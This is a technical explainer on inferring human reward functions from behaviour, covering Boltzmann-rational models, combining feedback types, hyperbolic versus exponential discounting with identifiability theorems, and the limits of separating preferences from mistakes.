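# Combining several models of a person to infer what they want: rationality, discounting and kinds of feedback

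## How a reward is inferred from what a person does

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a goal as a numerical score, and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the score. Sometimes a researcher is interested in the score itself, for example to learn what an animal or a poker player is trying to achieve. In other cases someone wants a robot to take over a task, and a robot that has learnt the purpose of the task can cope with a changed layout where a copied sequence of movements would fail.

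Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how they choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping when a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. An observer who assumes that she considered both packets will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, paying more, or getting fewer peanuts. If she never noticed the cheaper packet, her purchase is evidence of none of these. An assumed rule for how wants lead to behaviour is called a *human model*; some papers call it a "behavioural model" or "planner".

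Even when an observer has the right model of a person, a single act can be consistent with several motives. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) imagine a person who shows a robot how to set a table by placing a vase in the middle. The person may want the vase in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. More demonstrations can reduce this uncertainty, but they may not help an observer whose model of the person is wrong, because that observer may misread every new act in the same way.

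### States, rewards and values

Most of the mathematics uses a Markov decision process, a simple model of someone acting step by step. A *state* is the situation the person is in, an *action* is something the person can do there, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. The *reward function*, R, gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

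People act for the sake of later rewards as well as present ones, so the theory needs a way to add rewards up over time. The standard choice is *exponential discounting*: a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its full size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 now. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking that action in a given state and then following some policy. Q\*, the version that matters most here, supposes the best possible policy from the next step on:

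Q\*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state, acting as well as possible from there)

The reward inferred from a choice depends on the assumed model of the person, including how they discount future rewards. Suppose a woman can eat a biscuit now, which is worth 1 to her, or bake a cake and eat it three steps later, and she takes the biscuit. If she always picks the action with the higher Q-value and her discount factor γ is 0.9, the cake is worth at most 1.37 to her. If γ is 0.7, it may be worth as much as 2.92. An observer who does not know γ cannot tell whether she likes cake only mildly or is impatient. Hyperbolic discounting, under which preferences can reverse as time passes, adds further possible explanations for her choice.

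### From behaviour to a posterior

Because several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps them all and attaches a probability to each. The rule is Bayes' theorem with the human model written in:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R, human model) × P(R)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each candidate reward function before the observer sees any data. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would have behaved as this person did. The human model supplies this probability. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the observer sees the data. The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they sum to one.

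In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) set out this approach and suggested priors for different kinds of task. An observer with no idea of the rewards can treat all values within some range as equally likely. A prior that peaks at zero makes more sense where most states probably do not matter, and if the person is heading for a goal, the prior can favour a few high rewards among many low ones. They also proved that the policy with the lowest average loss over the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior's average reward function, so the observer can plan with a single reward function and still take the uncertainty into account. Because both averages are taken over the observer's own posterior, the result does not protect against a bad human model that has put the probability on the wrong rewards.

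The inference takes a lot of computation because a Q-value depends on everything that might happen later. Each candidate reward function therefore requires solving a separate planning problem, and a sampling program may have to solve thousands of them. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation with a method that proposes Q-values and calculates the rewards that would produce them, which is much easier than the reverse.

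### The Boltzmann formula

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from the strictest human model, in which the observed behaviour is optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions typically makes the same policy optimal. The set even includes the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that prefers the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Strict optimality also cannot account for mistakes. If a person picks A three times and B once, no reward function that ranks one above the other makes all four choices optimal.

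Ramachandran and Amir replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a graded one, in which better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q\*(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available to the person in that state. This model of the person is called *Boltzmann rationality*, and β (α in their paper) is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1. They also assumed that the person's policy stays the same over time, so that the observer can multiply the probabilities of separate actions. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, the method returns the most probable reward function under one of the priors that peak at zero.

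To test the approach, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect agents. One had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. Neither agent was built to follow the Boltzmann formula, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some error in its model of the person, though both agents were designed to be close to optimal.

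Ramachandran and Amir chose an exponential largely because it fitted their assumptions and was easy to work with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a better reason. Suppose a person settles for good enough, and their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. The Boltzmann formula is the maximum-entropy choice rule that fits this description, which means it adds the fewest assumptions to it. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

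*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(its total reward). The two versions can give different probabilities. For example, suppose there are three equally good routes to work, and two of them share their first road before forking. The action-by-action formula splits drivers evenly at the first junction and again at the fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The whole-path formula gives each route a third.

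Ziebart and colleagues compared the whole-path and action-by-action Boltzmann models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips not used for fitting, the whole-path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The difference between the two Boltzmann models is statistically significant but small. It is also a difference in how well they predict routes, and a model can predict routes well without identifying what the drivers cared about.

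For example, the formula can be applied to a choice between two options, A and B. Reward function 1 assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, and reward function 2 does the reverse. Each starts with a probability of 50%. The decision ends after one step, so the Q-values equal the rewards. The person picks A three times and B once.

At β = 1, a person with reward function 1 picks A with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. The likelihoods of the four choices are:

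- under reward function 1: 0.731³ × 0.269 = 0.105
- under reward function 2: 0.269³ × 0.731 = 0.0142

The priors are equal, so the posterior for reward function 1 is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.0142) = 0.881. At β = 5 the same calculation gives 0.99995. In general, the odds in favour of reward function 1 are exp(β × (picks of A − picks of B)), which is exp(2β) here, so β sets how much each choice shifts the odds.

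At both values of β, the observer infers that the person probably prefers A, but the observer's confidence in that inference affects what it should do. Suppose the observer must choose on the person's behalf, and a third option, C, is worth 0.9 under either reward function. At β = 1, A is worth 0.881 on average, so the observer should take C, but at β = 5, A is worth almost exactly 1 on average, so the observer should take A. *Regret* is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. If the observer takes C, the regret is 0.1 whichever reward function is true. If it takes A, the regret is 0 if its inference is right and 1 if it is wrong.

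The four choices also provide evidence about β. Averaged over the two reward functions, their probability is about 0.060 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 5, because a highly reliable person would almost never choose B by mistake. Setting β to 5 therefore gives a more confident answer but fits the choices worse. Observers can estimate β from people's choices, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often fixed it at a convenient value or left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

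### Other kinds of feedback as choices

Actions are only one source of evidence about what people want. People also answer questions, give instructions, push a robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann formula can cover all of these, under the name *reward-rational choice*. The observer has to supply two things. One is the set of options from which the person chose, whether or not anybody listed them. The other is a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, so that the reward function has something to score. If c is the option chosen and C the set of options, then:

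P(c | R, C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. When an option stands for a mix of possible behaviours, R(ψ(c)) is the average reward over the mix. The table gives some of the cases Jeon and colleagues worked out. In it, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

| Feedback type | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
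| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: the robot finishes its planned path |
| Instruction | The sentences the person might have said | An even mix of all trajectories that fit the sentence |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected of it |

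The inferred reward depends heavily on the options a person passed over. For example, a robot that never moves literally obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stand still could have said "Stay where you are". Under the formula, a reward function that favours standing still makes that sentence the more probable one, so hearing "Do not go into the water" counts against that reward function.

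Once every kind of feedback has this form, the observer can combine different kinds in one posterior by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind if necessary. For example, the person who picked A three times and B once might now add "take A", when she could have said "take B" or "take either". At β = 1, that sentence is e times as probable under reward function 1 as under reward function 2. It raises the odds of reward function 1 from 7.4 to 20.1, and its posterior probability from 0.881 to 0.953.

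The multiplication assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed. If a tired person gives a poor demonstration and a poor comparison on the same afternoon, an observer who multiplies the two will count one lapse twice. The person's choice of which feedback to give can also carry information. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen not to make a small correction, and Jeon and colleagues suggest treating that decision as one more choice, modeled in the same form as the others.

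Assuming the wrong set of options harms the inference more directly. In the peanut shopper's case, the observer's set contains two packets, but hers contained only one. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. It is greatest when the set is implicit, as with demonstrations, because nobody can see which options the person had in mind.

Feedback types also differ in how far they narrow the range of possible reward functions. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four types in a small simulated environment, assuming that the person makes no mistakes. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest range, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives at once while a comparison rules out a single ordering. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest range. Even unlimited feedback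 from a single environment left some reward functions that the observer could not tell apart.

### Three meanings of "combining"

Papers on reward inference use the word "combining" for three procedures, and good results with one of them are no evidence for the others.

An observer can combine several human models. One might describe a person who discounts exponentially and another a person who discounts hyperbolically, or the models might differ on whether a shopper saw both packets or only one. Each model gives its own likelihood for the same behaviour, and Bajgar and colleagues point out that the Bayesian calculation extends to cases where the observer is unsure which model is right. Such an *ensemble of human models* is meant to guard against *misspecification*, a difference between the assumed human model and how the person really behaves. Using an ensemble takes more computation, since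 each added model can mean a new round of planning problems.

Combining feedback types gives the observer more varied evidence, such as a demonstration, a sentence and a press of the off switch. The observer may still interpret all of it through one model of how people choose, as in reward-rational choice, which assumes Boltzmann rationality for every type of feedback. If that model is wrong, a robot that learns from five kinds of feedback can misinterpret all five for the same reason.

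Finally, engineers often train several neural networks to predict the reward, then average their outputs or measure how much they disagree. The networks in such a *neural reward ensemble* learn from the same kind of data under the same human model, and differ mainly in their random starting weights or in the sample of data each one receives. Disagreement among them is a useful sign that the data do not fully determine the reward function, but the networks can agree even when the human model is wrong. If a hundred networks are trained on a person's choices under the assumption that β = 5, and her real β is 1, they all share the error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

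## What proofs show about exponential and hyperbolic discounting

If a woman takes a biscuit now instead of a cake three steps later, an observer who assumes exponential discounting needs only her discount factor γ to work out the most that the cake could be worth to her. But experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes many people better. Someone who discounts hyperbolically can change her mind as a reward comes closer, even if she learns nothing new, so the observer must also make an assumption about how she deals with these changes of mind. Even if that assumption is right, much of her reward function can remain undetermined, however long the observer watches her.

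### Two discount formulas

Let d(t) be the weight that a person gives to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. In this notation exponential discounting is d(t) = γ^t. Hyperbolic discounting is:

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0

A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the weights for rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for each extra step of delay, while under hyperbolic discounting the multiplier rises as the reward gets further away. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with k = 1, the hyperbolic multiplier is 1/2 for the first step and 10/11 for the step from 9 to 10. A short extra delay therefore reduces the weight of a distant reward much less than that of a close one.

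Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but who 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day, which divides each sum by one plus the delay in days, produces this pattern. At first the larger sum is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the smaller one 100/31 = 3.23. Thirty days later they are worth 55 and 100. The preference switches when the smaller sum is nine days away, where both are worth 10 (100/10 and 110/11). An exponential discounter with a daily discount factor γ above 10/11 prefers the $110 on both occasions, and one with γ below 10/11 prefers the $100 on both.

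### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. He imagined someone who makes the best plan she can for consuming a fixed stock of goods over a period, and who can reconsider it later. By then, every remaining date is closer and its weight has changed, so she will keep her plan only if the weights of those dates relative to each other are the same as before. For example, if she decides in 1956 how to divide her consumption between 1957 and 1958, she will make the same decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

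Strotz treated time as continuous, but the argument is shorter in discrete steps. The relative weight of two neighbouring dates is d(t + 1)/d(t). As both dates approach, t falls, so the ratio has to be the same for every t if plans are to stay consistent. If the ratio is always γ, then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and so on, which is exponential discounting.

The proof applies to weights that depend only on how far away a reward is. Strotz distinguished these from weights that depend on the calendar date. A man may value champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday, but this extra weight stays the same as the date approaches, so it causes no inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter proved more generally that an agent whose weights can change with age is consistent exactly when its weights at every age are proportional to the ones it started with. An agent that gives full weight to every reward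 up to a fixed date, and none to later rewards, meets this condition without discounting exponentially.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not time-consistent, and Lattimore and Hutter show that it can end up with no reward at all. Suppose a reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on until the agent collects it, and the agent cares only about the present step and the next one. At every step it prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and collect 3/4.

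### The gym example and three kinds of agent

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a small example to show what an inconsistent person might do. A woman can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). Once she has joined, she can exercise (reward −16) or go home (reward 0). If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits on the next step (reward 30), and the episode ends. Her discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

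Seen from the start, joining and exercising is worth:

−1 + (−16)/2 + 30/3 = 1

Seen from inside the gym, exercising is worth:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

At the start she wants to join and exercise, but once inside the gym she wants to leave. Going home is worth 0 in both places, so exercising is worthwhile only if the benefits, which come one step after the effort, get more than 16/30 = 0.53 of the effort's weight. At the start she gives them (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.67 of its weight, but inside the gym only 0.5. An exponential discounter gives them γ times the effort's weight in both places, so she never changes her mind about exercising.

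When a person's preferences conflict in this way, there is no longer a single "best policy" for an observer to assume. Skalse and Abate define three possible agents:

- A *naive* agent makes the plan that looks best now and takes its first step, without foreseeing that she will abandon it. She joins the gym and then goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent foresees what she will do later and chooses the best action given that. She knows that she would not exercise, so she never joins.
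- A *resolute* agent makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. She joins and exercises, even though by then she would rather go home.

Under exponential discounting the three agents behave identically.

Each agent needs her own Q-function. In the formulas below, t is the number of steps since the start, and the later rewards are averages if chance plays a part:

- naive: Q_N(s, a) = R + (later rewards under the plan that looks best now, weighted by d(1), d(2), …)
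- sophisticated: Q_S(s, a) = R + (later rewards from what she will really do, weighted by d(1), d(2), …)
- resolute: Q_R(s, t, a) = d(t) × R + (later rewards under the best plan seen from the start, weighted by d(t + 1), d(t + 2), …)

The published definition of Q_R leaves out the factor d(t) in front of R. Without this factor, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/3 = −6, so the resolute agent goes home, which contradicts Skalse and Abate's description of her. With it, the value is −16/2 + 30/3 = 2.

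The Boltzmann version of each agent uses the matching Q-function in the Boltzmann formula. In the gym example, going home always has a Q-value of 0, and setting β = 1 gives the following figures.

| Agent | Q of joining | Chance of joining | Q of exercising, once inside | Chance of exercising, once inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Sophisticated | −1 | 27% | −1 | 27% |
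| Resolute | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |

The naive and resolute agents are indistinguishable at the start, and the naive and sophisticated agents are indistinguishable inside the gym. An observer who sees both choices can calculate a posterior over all three. The Boltzmann-sophisticated agent foresees her change of preference but not her own random errors, so her Q-value for joining assumes that she would certainly go home afterwards, although the formula gives her a 27% chance of exercising.

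The resolute agent's Q-function includes the time because which option she prefers can depend on how long ago she started planning. Suppose she can have a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. If she faces this choice at the start, the options are worth 2 and 3/2, so she takes the 2. If she faces it two steps after the start, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so she waits for the 3.

The sophisticated agent's Q-function, Q_S, may not be unique, because she may be indifferent tomorrow between two actions but care today which one she will take. Skalse and Abate assume that she picks at random among equally good actions, and they prove that exactly one Q_S then exists in every environment with a fixed maximum length.

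### Potential shaping

An observer cannot recover the reward function exactly, even when it knows which agent it is watching. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values. Raising the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount therefore does not change behaviour in that state.

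For exponential discounters, *potential shaping* is the change to the reward function that has this effect. To apply it, choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ = 0 at the end of the episode, and set:

R₂ = R₁ + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Every Q-value in state s then falls by Φ(s), and the differences between actions stay the same.

Suppose the woman at the gym discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9, and Φ is 30 in the state where she enjoys the benefits and 0 everywhere else. The reward for enjoying the benefits then falls from 30 to 0, and the reward for exercising rises from −16 to −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11. The original reward function describes a woman who hates exercise and loves its effects, and the new one describes a woman who likes exercise and gets nothing from it afterwards, but both women join and exercise with the same probabilities.

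A robot that plans for her with γ = 0.9 in this environment can use either reward function, because exercising has a Q-value of 11 under both. The choice between them matters if the robot uses another discount factor. With γ = 0.5, exercising has a Q-value of −1 under the original rewards and 11 under the alternative.

If a person is Boltzmann-rational and discounts exponentially, an observer who knows β, γ and the environment and has unlimited data can identify the person's reward function, but only up to potential shaping. Economists had found the same pattern in a closely related model of noisy choice. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions with the same choice probabilities can differ only by a potential that depends on the state.

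### Which rewards stay indistinguishable under hyperbolic discounting

Skalse and Abate extend this idea to any discount function. Two reward functions differ by *naive potential shaping* if their Q_N values in each state s differ by the same amount Φ(s) for every action, and by *sophisticated potential shaping* if the same is true of Q_S. There is no short formula for the new rewards, because a hyperbolic discounter's Q-value is not the immediate reward plus a fixed fraction of the next state's value. An observer can still calculate them by working backwards from the last step of the episode. Theorem 5 guarantees that this works for every choice of Φ.

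Theorem 6 shows that two reward functions give a Boltzmann-sophisticated agent the same behaviour exactly when they differ by sophisticated potential shaping. Theorem 7 is the same result for the Boltzmann-naive agent and naive potential shaping. With unlimited data on either agent's behaviour, an observer can rule out every reward function except those that differ from the true one by the corresponding kind of shaping, but cannot tell which of the remaining ones is true.

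In the gym example with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), we can again set the benefits of exercise to 0 instead of 30. For behaviour inside the gym to stay the same, exercising must keep its Q-value of −1, so its reward must now be −1. For the naive agent to behave the same at the start, joining must keep its Q-value of 1. Her best plan after joining is now to go home, which adds nothing, so the reward for joining must be 1. For the sophisticated agent, the same calculation leaves the reward for joining at −1.

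| Reward function | Join | Exercise | Enjoy benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative, if she is naive | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative, if she is sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone observing a naive woman therefore cannot tell whether she badly wants to be fit but gives up at the last moment, or whether she likes signing up for things, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. If she is sophisticated, she may be staying away because she knows she would not exercise, or because gyms don't benefit her.

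The right help depends on which of these possibilities is true. A robot that plans with exponential discounting and γ = 0.9 would have the naive woman join and exercise under the original rewards, a plan worth 8.9. Under the alternative, it would have her join and go home. The right plan still depends on the rewards if the robot instead uses her hyperbolic weights and carries out the plan she would have made at the start. Valued from the start with those weights, exercising after she joins adds 2 under the original rewards and subtracts 1/2 under the alternative.

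### Why the best exponential policy may remain unknown

Theorems 8 and 9 concern an observer who learns a reward function from a person with one discount function and then uses that reward function with a different discount function. To illustrate Theorem 8 with the biscuit and the cake, suppose that the woman discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, that the biscuit is worth 1 to her, and that the cake, three steps away, is worth 2. The cake's discounted value is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, so the biscuit is worth 0.5 more to her now. The difference would also be 0.5 if the biscuit were worth 0.5 and the cake nothing. At β = 1, she takes the biscuit 62% of the time in both cases.

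An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 should bake the cake if it is worth 2, because its discounted value is 2 × 0.729 ≈ 1.46. If the cake is worth nothing, he should eat the biscuit. Watching the woman forever will not show which policy is right for him.

The proof of Theorem 8 uses a choice of the same form. It adds some amount x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to a reward t steps away, which has no effect on a person with discount function d but does affect anyone who weights that delay differently. In the biscuit example x is −0.5, so the cake's reward falls by 2. By the theorem, whenever two discount functions differ at a delay short enough to occur, there is an environment in which every reward function has an alternative that leaves the observed person's behaviour unchanged but changes the behaviour of an agent with the other discount function. If that agent discounts exponentially,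 the alternative can also change which policy is optimal. The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents.

Theorem 8 guarantees only that such an environment exists, and it might be an unusual one. Theorem 9 covers almost every environment with a fixed maximum length. The only condition on the environment is that somewhere the person's action affects the chance that a particular state, other than the end of the episode, comes next. However, Theorem 9 also requires the two discount functions to give different weights to the next step. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both give that step a weight of 1/2, so Theorem 8 applies to this pair but Theorem 9 does not.

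In the gym example, the proof adds x to the reward for joining and subtracts 2x from the reward for each action available inside. With x = 12, joining is worth 11, exercising −40 and going home from the gym −24. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 behaves as before, because the 24 lost on the next step counts as 12 now, cancelling the 12 gained by joining. For an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the loss counts as 21.6, so one who would have joined under the original rewards now stays at home. Skalse and Abate write out the proof for the naive agent and say that the proofs for the other agents are analogous. For the resolute agent, the reasoning is less straightforward if the choice comes after the first step, because the relative weight she gives to the following step changes with time.

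Both theorems also apply to two exponential discounters with different values of γ, as the example with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 showed, so they don't depend on hyperbolic discounting. The problem arises from learning a reward function under one discount function and using it under another. Hyperbolic discounting makes this mismatch more likely, because most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume exponential discounting.

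### What the proofs assume, and what could reduce the ambiguity

The theorems cover only episodic environments, which Skalse and Abate define as those with a fixed maximum number of steps. A limit is needed because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so an endless supply of small rewards would have infinite value. The limit also means nobody can return to a state within an episode. To model a woman who decides every Monday whether to exercise, an observer would need a separate state for each Monday. Some of the supporting results extend to episodes that are certain to end but have no maximum length, such as tossing a coin until it lands heads. For the Boltzmann-resolute agent, Skalse and Abate leave the exact set of indistinguishable rewards as an open problem.

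A real observer knows less than the proofs assume and faces more ambiguity. The proofs assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state. Theorems 6 and 7 also assume that the observer knows β, the discount function and the kind of agent.

Other assumptions make the problem harder than it may be in practice. Rewards can take any values, and the observer sees the person in only one environment. The theorems show that misleading alternatives exist, but not how plausible they are. A sensible prior would give little probability to a woman who loves buying a gym membership and hates even walking out of the gym, but a woman who likes signing up and dislikes exercise would be harder to rule out.

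Researchers have tried to narrow the possibilities by restricting the reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation constraint to pick one reward function from each indistinguishable set. Such a constraint might fix the reward of one action in every state at zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors based on sparsity and rank. A sparsity prior favours reward functions with few non-zero entries. These restrictions give a unique answer, but that answer is right only if the restriction is true of the person. In the gym example, the original reward function has three non-zero rewards and the naive alternative has two, so a sparsity prior would favour the wrong one.

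Information from outside the gym would be more reliable. Suppose the woman says the benefits of exercise are worth 30 to her, and the observer has good reason to set the value of going home at 0. The observer can then infer from her behaviour inside the gym that exercising is worth −16, and next from her behaviour at the start that joining is worth −1. In this small example, the one extra fact removes all the ambiguity, provided that the observer has the right human model.

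Observing the same person in several environments can also help. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed this in 2021 for a related model with exponential discounting. The idea also applies to the gym example. At a second gym where the benefits arrive one step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/3 = −6 to the naive woman once she is inside under the original rewards, and at β = 1 she does it about 0.2% of the time. Under the alternative it is still worth −1, and she does it 27% of the time. The comparison works only if her rewards and her discounting are the same at both gyms.

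### Which preference is what the person wants?

An observer might know the woman's rewards, her discount function and what kind of agent she is, and still not know how to help her. She wants to exercise at the start but no longer wants to once she is in the gym. The observer cannot determine which of these preferences should count by collecting more data about her behaviour, because both are already known.

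One reason to side with the earlier preference is that it is more stable. She favours exercising except when she is inside the gym. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that as a decision moves further into the future, a hyperbolic discounter's ranking of policies approaches the one she would have if she did not discount. On this view, the wish to go home is a brief distortion caused by being too close to the effort.

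People also take steps to protect their earlier preferences. Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus, who asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The woman could similarly agree at the start to a penalty worth more than 1 if she leaves the gym without exercising. Once inside, she would then prefer to exercise and would avoid the penalty. Lattimore and Hutter's agent that waits for ever makes no such commitment. It follows its current preference at every step and ends up with nothing, a bad result by its preferences at every step.

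In some technical work, the earlier preference takes priority by definition. Lattimore and Hutter measure an inconsistent agent's regret from time zero, and Moghimi and colleagues design agents to maximise value as seen from time zero, which is what a resolute agent does. This standard is convenient but depends on where the model begins. For example, if the episode started inside the gym, a resolute agent would plan to go home.

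The case for the later preference is that the woman in the gym is the one who has to do the exercise. Her earlier plan gave that effort only half its weight because it was still a step away. Strotz argued that it is not rational to follow a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was. In real life she may also have learnt something since making the plan, such as that her knee hurts. Strotz's model rules this out by assuming that everything turns out as expected. An observer who treats every change of mind as impatience could force people to carry out plans they have good reasons to drop.

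A changing discount rate is not necessarily a mistake, either. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) points out that a group can have one even if each member discounts at a constant rate. Suppose one partner in a couple has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.5. If they average their weights, rewards one and two steps away get weights of 0.7 and 0.53. The multiplier for each further step therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.76, much as it does under hyperbolic discounting. The couple's joint preferences can then reverse over time, even though neither partner's own preferences ever do.

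One compromise, suggested by Strotz, is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually follow, as a sophisticated agent does. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes this as a strategy from which none of the person's future selves would want to deviate. For the woman at the gym, it means staying at home, which is worth 0 at the start and is better than paying for a membership she will not use. But this is only the best she can do alone. If a robot could help her keep to a better plan, we would still need to know whether she wants that help.

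A robot could also count neither preference and go by what the two have in common. The woman at the start and the woman in the gym agree about every reward and disagree only about how much delay matters. If the rewards are what she really wants and her impatience is an error, the robot could add up the rewards without discounting. This treats all impatience as a mistake, which she may not accept. It also requires the robot to know her rewards, and Theorem 7 shows that her behaviour may not reveal them. Without discounting, the best plan under the original rewards is to join and exercise, for a total of 13. Under the alternative rewards that fit a naive woman's behaviour equally well, the best plan is to join and go home, for a total of 1.

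## What proofs show when the model of the person is wrong

The theorems on discounting assumed that the observer knows how the woman at the gym turns her wants into actions, but a real observer has to guess. As Skalse and Abate point out, a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, so any human model in use today is probably wrong somewhere. Proofs about the effects of such errors seem to conflict. Some show that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inferred reward function, while others show that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model.

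### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that an observer cannot learn both the human model and the reward function from behaviour without further assumptions. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Every reward function fits that behaviour when paired with some human model, because under one possible model the person behaves this way whatever she wants.

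A woman who always takes the biscuit and never the cake may prefer biscuits and always pick the better option. Or she may prefer cake and always pick the worse option, or want neither and take biscuits out of habit. In general, a perfect maximiser of a reward function R behaves identically to a perfect minimiser of −R, since the action that scores highest under R scores lowest under −R. More observation can't distinguish them, because both models predict the same behaviour in every situation.

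Suppose a robot chooses between the two foods on her behalf, and one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If the robot picks one, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever food she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest possible regret, so without assumptions about her rationality, watching her gives the robot no better guarantee than tossing the coin.

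Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (what the person wants and how she chooses) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and some absurd pairs contain almost nothing else. One of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and has her always take the highest immediate reward. A realistic pair needs a longer program because it also has to record where she goes wrong and by how much. Reversing both what she wants and the mistakes she makes adds little more than a couple of minus signs to that program. The argument depends on an assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann state, that her mistakes are hard to calculate from her behaviour alone.

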